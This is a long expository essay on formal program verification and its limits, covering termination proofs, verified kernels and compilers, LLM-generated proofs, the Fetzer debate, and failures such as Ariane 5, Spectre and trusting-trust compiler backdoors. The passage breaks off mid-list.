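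If y is a positive whole number, each pass lowers r by at least 1. By the invariant, r never goes below 0, so the loop makes at most x passes. To prove that a loop stops, programmers usually look for a whole number like r that every pass lowers and that cannot fall forever. Robert Floyd described this method in 1967. In Lamport's terms, the invariant establishes a safety property, that the program never gives a wrong answer, and the falling number establishes a liveness property, that the program eventually gives an answer.

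Nobody knows of a suitable quantity for some very short loops. The most famous starts with a positive whole number n and repeats the following until n is 1:

- If n is even, halve it.
- If n is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1.

From 7, the loop goes through 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it reaches 1. From 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop stops from every starting number. Computers have confirmed this for every starting number up to at least 2⁶⁸, but nobody has proved it in general.

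The engineer can easily find an invariant for this loop, namely that n is always a positive whole number. But n can't serve as the falling quantity, because it rises whenever it is odd. If the conjecture is true, the number of remaining passes would work, since it falls by 1 each time. To use it, though, she would first have to know that it is always finite, which is what she is trying to prove.

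She can avoid the problem by changing the program. If she adds a counter that ends the loop after 10,000 passes, the number of passes left falls each time, which immediately proves that the loop stops. But the loop may now report that it reached the limit before finishing, and the rest of her program has to handle that result.

### Admitting only what a checker can approve

Sometimes a builder has to run programs that other people wrote. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed a way to do this called proof-carrying code. The owner of the machine publishes a safety rule, and a supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rule. A checker on the owner's machine works out from the program's text exactly what needs proving, then checks whether the supplier's proof establishes it. Checking the proof is routine, even though the supplier may have spent months writing it.

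The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether anyone has tampered with it. If somebody altered the program on the way, the checker rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered version, in which case that version also obeys the rule.

Linux has a related arrangement for small programs that users load into its kernel, the central part of the operating system that controls the machine, for example to inspect network traffic. Users write these programs in a restricted language called eBPF, and the eBPF verifier examines each one before it runs. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values each variable could have. It allows a program to read byte number i of a network packet only if the program has already checked that i is less than the packet's length. If the programmer leaves out this check because they know for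 some other reason that i is always small enough, the verifier rejects the program even though it is safe.

For years the verifier also rejected every program with a loop, but since 2019 it has accepted loops that it can follow to the end within a fixed limit. It would presumably still reject the division loop for arbitrary x and y, because the programmer has no way to give it the invariant. A checker for proof-carrying code could accept the same loop if its proof were attached.

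Both arrangements aim to meet Pérez-Acle's condition O ⊆ A ⊆ P, which is to admit every obligatory program and only permitted ones. His Theorem 4 states when a gatekeeper can do this. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet the condition exactly when some set A that satisfies it is decidable, because such a gatekeeper is itself a procedure for deciding A, and any procedure for deciding A can serve as the gatekeeper. By the same argument, a gatekeeper that may never reach a verdict on some programs needs only a confirmable A.

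Pérez-Acle puts the eBPF verifier in the decidable group and proof-carrying code in the confirmable one, because a search for a proof will find one if it exists but may otherwise never end. If the gatekeeper must admit every permitted program, then O, A and P are the same set, and for the lift's door rule that set isn't confirmable.

His smallest example of success is a gatekeeper that must admit every program made of two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. The gatekeeper identifies these programs by checking their code. They are all safe, keep the secret and answer every request, so the gatekeeper can meet all its requirements by admitting them and nothing else. A lift manufacturer could apply the same method more usefully by admitting all controllers that have exactly the four rules and differ only in how long the doors wait.

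Such lists leave out some safe programs. Pérez-Acle's crude test, which looks only for the forbidden operation, admitted less than half of the safe systems with five states. A similar test for secrecy, which admits only systems that never publish anything, admitted 35.3 per cent of the safe systems with three states and 10.9 per cent of those with five. He notes that these low shares result from the crudeness of the tests and not from undecidability, because other methods can classify such small systems exactly.

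How much it matters that a checker rejects some safe programs depends on whether the program can still be changed. If the checker rejects half of all safe programs, someone with a finished safe program that she can't change has about an even chance of having it rejected. But an engineer who knows the rule in advance can write a program that passes. If an eBPF program is rejected because it lacks a comparison, its author can usually add one.

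### Building AI from parts that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the constructive reply to AI. They assume that somebody has already written a judge, a program J that takes an input i and an output o and returns 1 if the output is acceptable for that input and 0 if it isn't. A model M is aligned, in their sense, if

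J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i.

No algorithm can decide for every model whether it has the desired property. Some researchers therefore suggest that engineers start with a finite set of parts proved to have the property, and join them only by operations proved to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there is no limit to how many such systems people can build.

Their main example of such a property is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network carries out a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. Joining two layers also gives a fixed number of operations, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes.

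Good behaviour is harder to preserve when components are combined. Suppose a component must never raise a lift's speed by more than 10 units. A component that adds 6 meets the requirement, but two in a row add 12. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the joining operations to preserve the property, but the example shows that finding such operations is most of the work. They don't supply any for alignment in general, and they leave applying the idea to language models for later.

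Melo and colleagues also describe a shortcut that works for any model that always halts. The system runs the model and passes its output to the judge, J. If J rejects the output, the system replaces it with a default answer that J accepts. The system therefore satisfies J on every input, although the default answers may make it less useful. In the same way, a lift could check the door locks before carrying out each motor command. That check is short because the rule is short, but a judge of whether advice is harmless would be far harder to write. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

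Loops bring back the possibility that the system never finishes. A language model writes one piece of text at a time until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so systems cut it off after a fixed number of pieces. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole run, or a built-in parameter that eventually forces the system into a final state.

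They also suggest giving the system a score, U = R − C, where R is its reward for the state it has reached and C is a cost that depends on the time t. They ask that C always rise and eventually exceed every possible reward. These two conditions don't guarantee that the system stops. Suppose that by step t it can reach a reward of 10 − 2/t, and that the cost is 11 − 1/t. The cost always rises, and from the second step onwards it is greater than any reward. But the score is −1 − 1/t, which also rises, from −2 to −1.5 to about −1.33 over the first three steps. A system that maximised this score would always do better by continuing. The exponential cost in their own example avoids this problem if rewards are bounded, and a counter avoids it whatever the rewards are.

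Melo and colleagues also claim that if a system is certain to halt, its other non-trivial properties become decidable. This is false when there is no limit on the inputs. No procedure can decide which of the programs that always halt return 0 on every input. If J accepts only the answer 0, those programs are exactly the aligned ones.

If inputs can have at most L bits, there are 2^L inputs of full length, and anyone can settle the question by trying every input. Melo and colleagues include this limit on input length when they discuss neural networks, but leave it out of their general conclusion. They accept that the check may take far too long to carry out, and suggest aiming for about 2^80 cases instead of 2^1,000,000. But 80 bits is only ten characters of ordinary text, and a computer checking a billion inputs per second would need about 38 million years to try all 2^80.

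Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection. An AI that rewrites itself may next run in some other finite configuration, so the guarantee has to cover every such configuration. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for confirming that a statement is true in all finite structures.

This is a good objection to relying on exhaustive search while the system grows without limit. It doesn't affect an engineer who has one controller of known size, because the theorem isn't about any single structure. Nor does it rule out a proof that covers every size at once. The invariant for division holds for all whole numbers, and Lamport's argument about the buffer holds for any capacity. No method finds such a proof for every true statement, but an engineer only needs a proof of the statement about her own system. The objection therefore doesn't rule out joining proven parts, because the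 proof that the joining operations preserve the property covers every system they can produce.

### A kernel and a compiler

People have built real systems this way, at great expense. The best known is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system kernel that controls what other programs can reach). He, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* that seL4's developers used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that all of its C code meets a formal specification. This implies that the code never crashes or does anything whose effect the C language leaves undefined. Later proofs established that the kernel enforces its rules on access and on the flow of information between programs.

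Much of the proof consists of invariants. He and colleagues discuss a theorem about capabilities, which are tokens that entitle a program to use some part of the machine. The theorem is that if the kernel's memory contains no references to objects that no longer exist, it still contains none after the kernel swaps two capabilities. The human-written proof takes only three steps, but it relies on a large library of facts already proved about the kernel.

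The developers also designed the kernel to suit the proof. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had avoided several features of C that are hard to reason about, such as jumps to arbitrary labels, and had restricted the points at which an interrupt could pause the kernel's work.

The work still took a great deal of labour. He and colleagues report about 10,000 lines of C, more than 100,000 lines of proof and roughly 20 person-years of effort, which is about 500 lines of finished code per person-year.

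CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is the other standard example. Its developers used the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, to prove that the compiled code behaves only in ways the source program allows, provided the source program's behaviour is well defined. An ordinary compiler can turn a correct lift controller into an incorrect one, so a proof about the source code gives much stronger grounds for confidence in the compiled program if the compiler has a proof too.

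In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a good test of whether this proof had made a difference. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled these programs with many compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed or silently produced wrong code. In CompCert, they found a few faults in parts the proof didn't cover, but none in the verified middle stages, even after about six years of processor time spent looking for wrong code. All the other compilers had faults in their middle stages.

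This is strong evidence, because the testers used the same method on every compiler and were trying to find faults. CompCert may have done better partly because it attempts fewer optimisations than its larger competitors, and so has fewer opportunities for error. But that is consistent with Dijkstra's advice to write only what one can prove.

### Proofs that language models write

At 500 lines a year, few organisations could afford to prove their software correct, but language models are reducing the cost. They suit the work because a sound checker rejects any wrong proof, so a model can fail many times before it finds a correct one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how developers also use the checker in training, so that a model learns from its successes and failures without people grading its attempts.

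*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, in which models received formal specifications and had to write programs together with proofs. The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas Lean needs explicit steps. The sets of tasks also differed, so these figures don't compare the languages on equal terms.

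Bursuc and colleagues found that success on an older set of Dafny problems, where the program already exists and only the proof is missing, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The 96 per cent figure counts a problem as solved if any of the models solved it, and the best single model reached 89 per cent. Most of their own tasks required only one function, and a handful of the specifications had trivial solutions.

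He and colleagues tested their system on theorems from the seL4 proof, which is closer to real engineering. A small language model suggests the next step, and Isabelle carries it out. Other tools repair faulty steps and discard any that lead to a statement with a counterexample. The system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems, while an earlier system had proved 88 out of 1,077, or about 8 per cent. People had already written the theorems and the supporting library, so proving the theorems is only part of the work that originally took 20 person-years. When He and colleagues asked two general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, for the three-step proof about capabilities, both failed and cited facts that aren't in the library.

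Results vary between models. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) reports a pilot study in which six openly available models had one attempt at each of 100 theorems. The best model proved 12, and three proved none. A low success rate makes proofs harder to obtain, but it doesn't make an accepted proof less reliable.

More recent projects have used AI agents to write whole systems along with their proofs. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that translates programs into machine code as they run. Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote the engine, the tests and the proofs, with one researcher guiding them. The first version took about ten working days and the whole project four weeks. Agents made 1,395 of the 1,411 changes recorded in the main version of the code. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Hickey reports that he directed agents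 for five weeks to produce a chain of proofs from application code, through a compiler, to a processor design. Both accounts come from the people who ran the projects.

Researchers and AI agents at Google DeepMind proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification. The proof is so long that no person is likely to read all of it. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines on the mathematics behind the protocol and 5.3 million on the individual machine instructions.

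Hickey says that no human reviewed any of his proofs. He reserved his attention for the statements to be proved, the designs and the decisions. Nobody in such a project has a maker's knowledge of the proof, or perhaps even of the program. If people are entitled to trust the result, it is because a sound checker accepted the proof and somebody understands what the specification requires.

Writing the specification has been harder to delegate to a model. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 real faults to fix in large, widely used programs. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. The model resolved 85.0 per cent of the problems unaided and 95.1 per cent when it was given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than it did without one, and only 56 per cent of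 its specifications passed an audit.

These specifications usually covered only part of what the program had to do. One of the faults in the collection made a plotting program cut off the edges of its graphs. The correct specification requires a frame that contains every point and has a point on each of its four sides. If the specification required only the first condition, it would allow a frame a thousand times too large, and a checker would verify a program that drew such frames.

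*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes similar trouble with xv6, a small operating system. When the researchers asked an agent to reason about memory at a more abstract level, it began rewriting every specification to mention individual bits. But having an agent attempt a proof took so little effort that the researchers could start from an unfinished specification, see exactly where the proof failed, and correct the specification there.

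## What a proof about a program takes for granted

The argument from the lift controller's four rules shows that no series of signals leads to the state "motor on, doors unlocked". That state is a pair of values in the controller's memory, and the argument doesn't cover the relay that feeds current to the motor. If the relay's contacts have welded together, the controller can record "motor off" while the car leaves the landing with its doors open, even though the argument contains no mistake.

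A proof about a program takes some hardware, tools and assumptions for granted. Engineers call these its trusted base. For the lift, they include the relay, the door sensors, the chip, and the compiler that translated the engineer's program. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that proofs can never guarantee what a program will do, because a running program is a physical thing.

### Fetzer's argument

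Fetzer was attacking a claim that Hoare made in 1969. Hoare had called programming an exact science, because in principle people can work out all the consequences of running a program from its text, by deduction alone. The reply in Fetzer's *Program Verification* (1988) comes down to this:

1. A proof establishes facts about abstract things, such as an algorithm.
2. A program running on a machine is part of a physical system.
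3. People can learn what a physical system will do only with the help of experience, which is never conclusive.
4. So no proof by itself establishes what a machine will do when it runs a program.

He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten verification researchers called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter to the journal. They said that Fetzer had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee, and that many technical papers carefully described the limits of proofs. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had promised such a guarantee. He distinguished "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from "relative" verification, which applies to them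 but isn't conclusive.

The evidence about Hoare is less clear than Fetzer suggested. Hoare wrote that people can deduce the consequences of running a program "in any given environment", but several people who quoted him left those words out. The logician Jon Barwise was one of them, and the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out the omission in a letter to him. Barwise replied that the missing words didn't settle the matter, because "environment" could mean the program's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

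### Proofs about models

Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gave the most useful analysis of the dispute. He distinguished a phenomenon from a mathematical model of it, and called treating the two as the same thing the "Fallacy of Identification". A proof of a program's correctness is a proof about a model of the computer. It also applies to the real computer if the model fits.

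The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple account of what it means for a model to fit. Let h be a rule that assigns a state of the model to each state of the machine, for example by reading a certain voltage as "motor on". The model fits if, for all machine states s and t,

s → t in the machine ⇒ h(s) → h(t) in the model,

where the arrow between states means that the system can go from the first to the second in one step. Suppose that the lift's machinery starts in a state that h reads as "motor off, doors locked", and that every physical step corresponds to a step that the four rules permit. Then the machinery can never reach a state that h reads as "motor on, doors unlocked", because the model can't reach that state. The result about the model carries over to the machine.

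The welded relay breaks the condition. If h determines the motor's state from the current in its windings, the doors can unlock while h still gives "motor on", a step that none of the rules permits. A technician would have to test the relay with a meter to find out whether it has welded.

Barwise agreed with Fetzer that there is usually no way to prove mathematically that a model fits the thing it describes. But that is true of all applied mathematics, and people still use it to predict eclipses and design bridges. He concluded that proofs about programs can support well-justified beliefs about machines, though not certainty. He also thought such beliefs were easier to justify for computers than for most physical things, because people can be fairly sure that a model fits something they have built themselves and understand reasonably well.

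This is an advantage of maker's knowledge. A geologist has to find a model that fits the rock, whereas a chip manufacturer can start with the model, arrange the silicon to match it, and throw away the chips that fail their tests. But the engineer who buys the chip has to rely on the manufacturer's work.

Other critics tried to narrow the gap between program and machine. Barwise reports that William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young carried the analysis down to logic gates, the circuits that combine individual bits. They accepted that a physical gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but thought the difference too small to matter. John Dobson and Brian Randell argued that a proof gives evidence that a program will run correctly but doesn't explain why it does. They thought a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

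Peter Ladkin (2019) replies in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, that verification compares a program with a specification. If every possible behaviour satisfies the specification, one line of logic proves that the program meets it, even on a real machine, so some proofs of this kind are possible. But such a specification is no use to a passenger, and Fetzer's conclusion still holds for any specification that a broken machine could violate.

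*Meanings as programs* (2025) holds that programs are mathematical objects, so their properties are theorems in the ordinary sense. In this sense of "program", verifying programs is plainly possible, but Fetzer can apply his point to the machines that run them instead.

### What survives

A proof establishes a conditional statement:

A ⇒ S,

where S is the specification and A says that everything in the trusted base works as the model describes. Fetzer was right that the proof doesn't establish A, and his critics mostly accepted this. But he gave no good reason to think that the conditional is worth little. Before the proof, the controller might have failed because of a mistake in its logic or because of a fault in the machinery. After it, only the machinery and the other assumptions remain to be checked.

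Sometimes the engineer can put numbers on this. Suppose that A consists of n separate assumptions, and that p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that each one fails on a given journey. Then

P(S fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

If there are five assumptions and each fails at most once in ten million journeys, the specification fails at most once in two million. This bound holds even if the assumptions aren't independent, and the true rate may be lower, because a failed assumption doesn't always cause harm. But the bound doesn't account for any assumption the engineer forgot to list.

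By 1990 the two sides were closer than their letters suggest. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), a message to an online discussion group, Fetzer accepted that proofs should be one of several ways of assessing software. He still denied that they should be the main one, and thought testing mattered most when lives were at stake. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) says Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.

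The developers of seL4, a microkernel with a machine-checked proof, still test it. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they test the code that the proof takes for granted and the versions of the kernel that it doesn't cover. They also test how fast the verified code runs and whether it does what its users expect.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The officers assessing the threat didn't believe it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen, and the station was picking up its own radar signals reflected from the surface, which its designers hadn't thought of.

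The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith opened a talk on nuclear war with the story of a warning system that mistook the moon for an attack. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), he argued that a proof that the system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. A proof compares a program with a model of its task, and if the model leaves out the moon, the program can match the model perfectly and still report an attack.

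Smith thought every model has to leave things out, because nobody could reason about the world in all its detail. But a computer acts on the world itself. One of his examples is traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal. Bicycles contain too little metal, so their riders can wait at a red light for a long time. Similarly, a lift that detects passengers in its doorway with a beam of light may close its doors on a dog's lead, which is too thin to block the beam.

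Smith pointed out that logicians have a precise theory of how a program or a description corresponds to a model, but no comparable theory of how a model corresponds to the world. That still fairly describes what proofs offer. People can nevertheless have good evidence about whether a model fits the world. Anyone can take a bicycle to the traffic lights and see whether they respond correctly, and engineers can improve their models after mistakes of this kind. But as Smith said, they need to survive the mistakes first, which is less certain with nuclear weapons.

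In a draft called *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that engineers should write two specifications for any program that acts on the world. His example is a program that tells pilots when to land. The first specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for instance by requiring it to clear a plane for landing only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this is a purely mathematical question. The second is that the planes land safely, which also depends on the radar, the radio and the pilots. McCarthy thought that with a good enough theory of those things, people could prove that a program meeting the first specification also meets the second.

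An exchange in the same online discussion as Fetzer's message shows how easily people confuse the two. The computer scientist Ralph Johnson mentioned the Therac-25, a radiation machine that had killed patients, as he understood it, by emitting too much power. He wrote that if he had been building it, he would have found the one routine that turned on the beam and made it reject any power above a safe limit. He would then have known that the program could never command a fatal dose.

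Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits about the accidents, replied that the machine had released the correct amount of radiation. The filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient wasn't in place. Johnson could have proved his rule about the beam without preventing these deaths.

### Proofs that nobody reads

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had attacked verification for a different reason nine years before Fetzer. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that a proof doesn't make mathematicians confident in a theorem until other people have worked on the proof. Colleagues listen to the proof and look for mistakes. If they believe it, they simplify it, generalise it and use the theorem in their own work, and each success adds to everyone's confidence.

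Published proofs often fail this process. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. De Millo and colleagues also describe an American group and a Japanese group whose long calculations about the same topological object gave contradictory results. Neither group could find an error in the other's proof. The Japanese group reconsidered its proof only when a third group's proof agreed with the American result.

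Proofs about programs are long and dull, and nobody is eager to tell a friend about one. So De Millo and colleagues concluded that people can never come to believe such proofs gradually, as they do theorems, and must accept them blindly or not at all.

McCarthy replied that the aim had always been to have computers check these proofs, because everyone knew that people would find the work too tedious. A machine checks every step equally thoroughly, which answers the worry about undetected mistakes in the reasoning, as long as the checker is sound. Machine checking can also be more reliable than human reading. By 2005, Georges Gonthier had used the proof assistant Coq to check a complete proof of the four-colour theorem, which Kempe's readers had wrongly believed he had proved.

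The readers De Millo and colleagues described looked for mistakes in the steps, but they also asked whether the theorem was interesting and whether it meant what its author thought. A proof checker only checks the steps, so people still have to read the specification. Specifications are usually far shorter than proofs, so people can reasonably give them the attention they can't give the proofs.

### A rocket outside its model

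Smith's warning about models came true on 4 June 1996, when the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into flight. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The official inquiry's report explains what happened.

One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number grew too large. The program treated this as a serious error, and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had just shut down for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's error data as flight data and swung the engines as far as they would go.

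The routine aligned the guidance unit before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because that had been useful on Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 it served no purpose once the rocket had left the ground.

The Ariane 4 engineers identified seven conversions that could overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save processor time, because they judged that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was correct for Ariane 4, and a checker would rightly have accepted a formal proof that assumed "the value stays below 32,768". The people who reused the code for Ariane 5 had the design but didn't act on the reason it was safe, and nobody included the new rocket's flight path in the unit's specification.

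The program had not changed, so this failure is hard to find by looking at the program alone. A proof helps if the engineers keep its assumptions with the code and check them again before installing the code anywhere new, such as when they put a lift controller in a taller building with a faster motor.

### A processor that guesses

A proof about machine code also needs a description of the processor, and these descriptions sometimes contain small mistakes. When Yang and colleagues tested the verified compiler CompCert, they found that it could produce an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the 16-bit field for that number couldn't hold anything below −32,768. The processor description used in the proof had left out this limit. Another program, the assembler, rejected the instruction before anyone could run it.

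In January 2018, researchers announced two much larger gaps, which they named Spectre and Meltdown. When a program has to wait for a value that determines which instructions come next, a modern processor saves time by guessing and carrying on. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, leaving the program's memory and answers as they would have been if it had waited. But some traces remain, such as data fetched on the wrong guess, which can stay in the processor's cache, a small, fast store.

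One form of Spectre goes as follows:

1. A program checks that position i lies within a list before reading the entry there. An attacker supplies a value of i that is too large.
2. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads a secret number v from beyond the end of the list.
3. Still guessing, it uses v to choose which part of a second list to read, and that part enters the cache.
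4. The processor discovers its mistake and discards v. The attacker then times how long it takes to read each part of the second list. The quick one reveals v.

The eBPF verifier requires the same check as the first step before a program may read a network packet. Jann Horn, a security researcher at Google, showed that an attacker could read the Linux kernel's private memory using eBPF programs that the verifier had accepted. In the verifier's model of the machine, those programs never read beyond the limit.

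Meltdown was simpler and mostly affected Intel processors. It let an ordinary program read memory that the hardware was supposed to reserve for the operating system.

Spectre and Meltdown damaged some of seL4's guarantees but not others. Neither attack changes what the kernel's instructions compute, so the proof that its code meets its specification still held, and so did the guarantee that programs can't alter data without permission. The guarantee of secrecy was damaged. The seL4 proof about information flow covered information that passes through memory and registers, but its authors had said that it left out timing, and the attacks gave a practical way to steal secrets through timing. On affected Intel machines, the developers changed the kernel so that most of its memory is out of reach while an ordinary program runs.

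In Pérez-Acle's distinction between observers with and without a clock, these attackers have one. Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom and Gernot Heiser, who works on seL4, argued in 2018 that better proofs about software couldn't close the gap alone. Processor manufacturers would first have to promise more about timing and provide ways to clear the hidden traces, because their published descriptions aren't detailed enough for anyone to prove that programs can't communicate through those traces.

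### Faults around verified code

Most verified programs depend on ordinary code that reads files, sends messages or starts the program. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied how much trouble this causes in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Distributed systems are programs that run on several machines at once and have to stay consistent if messages go missing.

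Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults by reading code and testing. They located them as follows:

| Part of the system | Faults |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

In Verdi, for example, a server that crashed while saving a copy of its state could lose data, because the connecting code didn't save the copy safely. One of the faults in the tools could make a program appear to have passed when the proof search had stopped early.

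Finding no faults in the verified protocols is impressive, since such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. It agrees with what Yang and colleagues found in CompCert, and Paulson concludes from such evidence that people don't find bugs in verified code. But users of these systems could still lose data. Most of the faults were in a fairly small amount of code at the edge of the verified part, which suggests where to look.

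In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported another such fault in libcrux, an encryption library that its developers had partly verified by machine. Given the same input, the library produced different keys and signatures on different computers. Some Arm processors lack an instruction that libcrux uses to scramble data, so on those processors it used a handwritten replacement. The replacement was wrong, and it was in a layer that the proofs assumed was correct. Comparing the results from two computers was enough to expose the fault.

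In 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof in Lean that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. In more than 100 million automatic test runs, he found no memory faults in the compression code itself, but he found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. Another fault, in the unverified code that reads archive files, let a malformed file crash the program.

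### Borrowed tools

An engineer who checks all these layers still has to compile her program, and she almost certainly didn't write the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, discussed this problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

Compilers are programs too, and developers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson showed that someone could alter a compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it compiles a particular program. The altered compiler could also recognise its own source code and pass the alteration on to each new version, so the culprit could then remove every trace of it from the source. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but the compiled program would still contain the backdoor.

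Thompson's moral was, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick could work at lower levels, such as a processor's internal code. Taken strictly, this would leave nobody with any code to trust, since nobody makes a whole computer and all its software alone. But it does show that maker's knowledge covers less than one might assume. The lift engineer knows which rules she wrote because she wrote them. The compiler produced the instructions the chip will carry out, so she depends on other makers to know what those are, much as Carol depended on Bob's report of the chess move.

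Something similar to Thompson's attack happened in 2015, when attackers distributed altered copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps, through file-sharing sites in China. Developers who used these copies produced apps containing hidden code that collected information about users' phones. One of these apps was a version of WeChat, a messaging app with hundreds of millions of users. The developers could have read every line of their own source without finding the hidden code.

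David A. Wheeler published a defence in 2005 and developed it further in his doctoral thesis of 2009. It requires a second compiler from an independent source. Let A be the compiler under suspicion, in the form that the machine runs, and let s be the source text from which A is supposed to have come. If A is honest, using it to compile s gives A again. Let T be the second compiler. The engineer then does the following:

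1. Compile s with T, and call the result X.
2. Compile s with X, and call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X will usually look very different from A, because two compilers rarely choose the same instructions. But if T compiled s correctly, X behaves as s specifies, and so does A if it has no hidden alteration. X and A should then produce the same output when they compile s. X's output is Y and A's output is A itself, so Y should be identical to A. If A contains a hidden alteration that isn't in s, and T hasn't added the same one, Y will lack it and won't match A.

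T only has to translate s correctly. It can fail on other programs or even contain malicious code. Wheeler tried the method on GCC, a very large and widely used compiler, with an Intel compiler as T, and the two versions of GCC matched exactly. To defeat the test, an attacker would have had to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

The check still assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same text, and the engineer still has to trust the machine and the program that compares the files. A match shows only that A corresponds to s. If somebody has put a backdoor in s itself, both compilers will translate it, and the engineer will have to find it by reading s.

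Verified compilers guard against accidental mistakes in translation, but they don't by themselves rule out Thompson's attack. CompCert's proof is about its source text. To get a compiler that runs, its developers translate that text into the programming language OCaml and then use the ordinary OCaml compiler, which nobody has proved correct. An altered OCaml compiler could produce a corrupted CompCert without affecting the proof.

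CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml, removes this step. Its developers used the proof assistant HOL4 to derive, by logical inference, the machine code the compiler produces when it compiles its own source. They also obtained a theorem that this machine code behaves as the source specifies. Users of that code don't have to trust another compiler to have translated it correctly, but they still have to trust the model of the processor, the processor itself, and HOL4, which runs on software compiled in the ordinary way.

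## Whether a proof system can vouch for itself

Users of CakeML's machine code still have to trust HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the theorem about it. An obvious next step is to have a proof assistant check itself, which means establishing two claims. The first is that the program accepts only valid proofs in its formal system, F. This is an ordinary statement about a program, and F may well be able to prove it. The second is that F proves nothing false, and therefore never proves 0 = 1. If F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, Gödel's second theorem implies that F can't prove even that it never proves 0 = 1.

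An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. So even if F proved its own consistency, that would give the engineer no reason to trust F.

The theorem is a bigger problem for the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of justifying strong systems using only weak and uncontroversial methods. If F already contains those methods, they can't prove that F is consistent, because then F could prove it too. Any proof of F's consistency has to use something that F lacks. For example, Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent uses only elementary arithmetic and one extra principle of induction, which Peano arithmetic can't prove.

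### HOL Light's check of itself

In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light, a proof assistant he wrote, to verify a detailed model of its own kernel, the roughly 400 lines of code that every theorem has to pass through. He assigned a set to each type of object in the logic, then showed that every rule of inference produces only true statements when applied to true statements. The rules can therefore never prove "false".

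This can't work for the whole logic at once, so Harrison did it in two ways:

- He removed the axiom of infinity, which says that there are infinitely many objects. Ordinary HOL Light then proved that the weakened logic was consistent.
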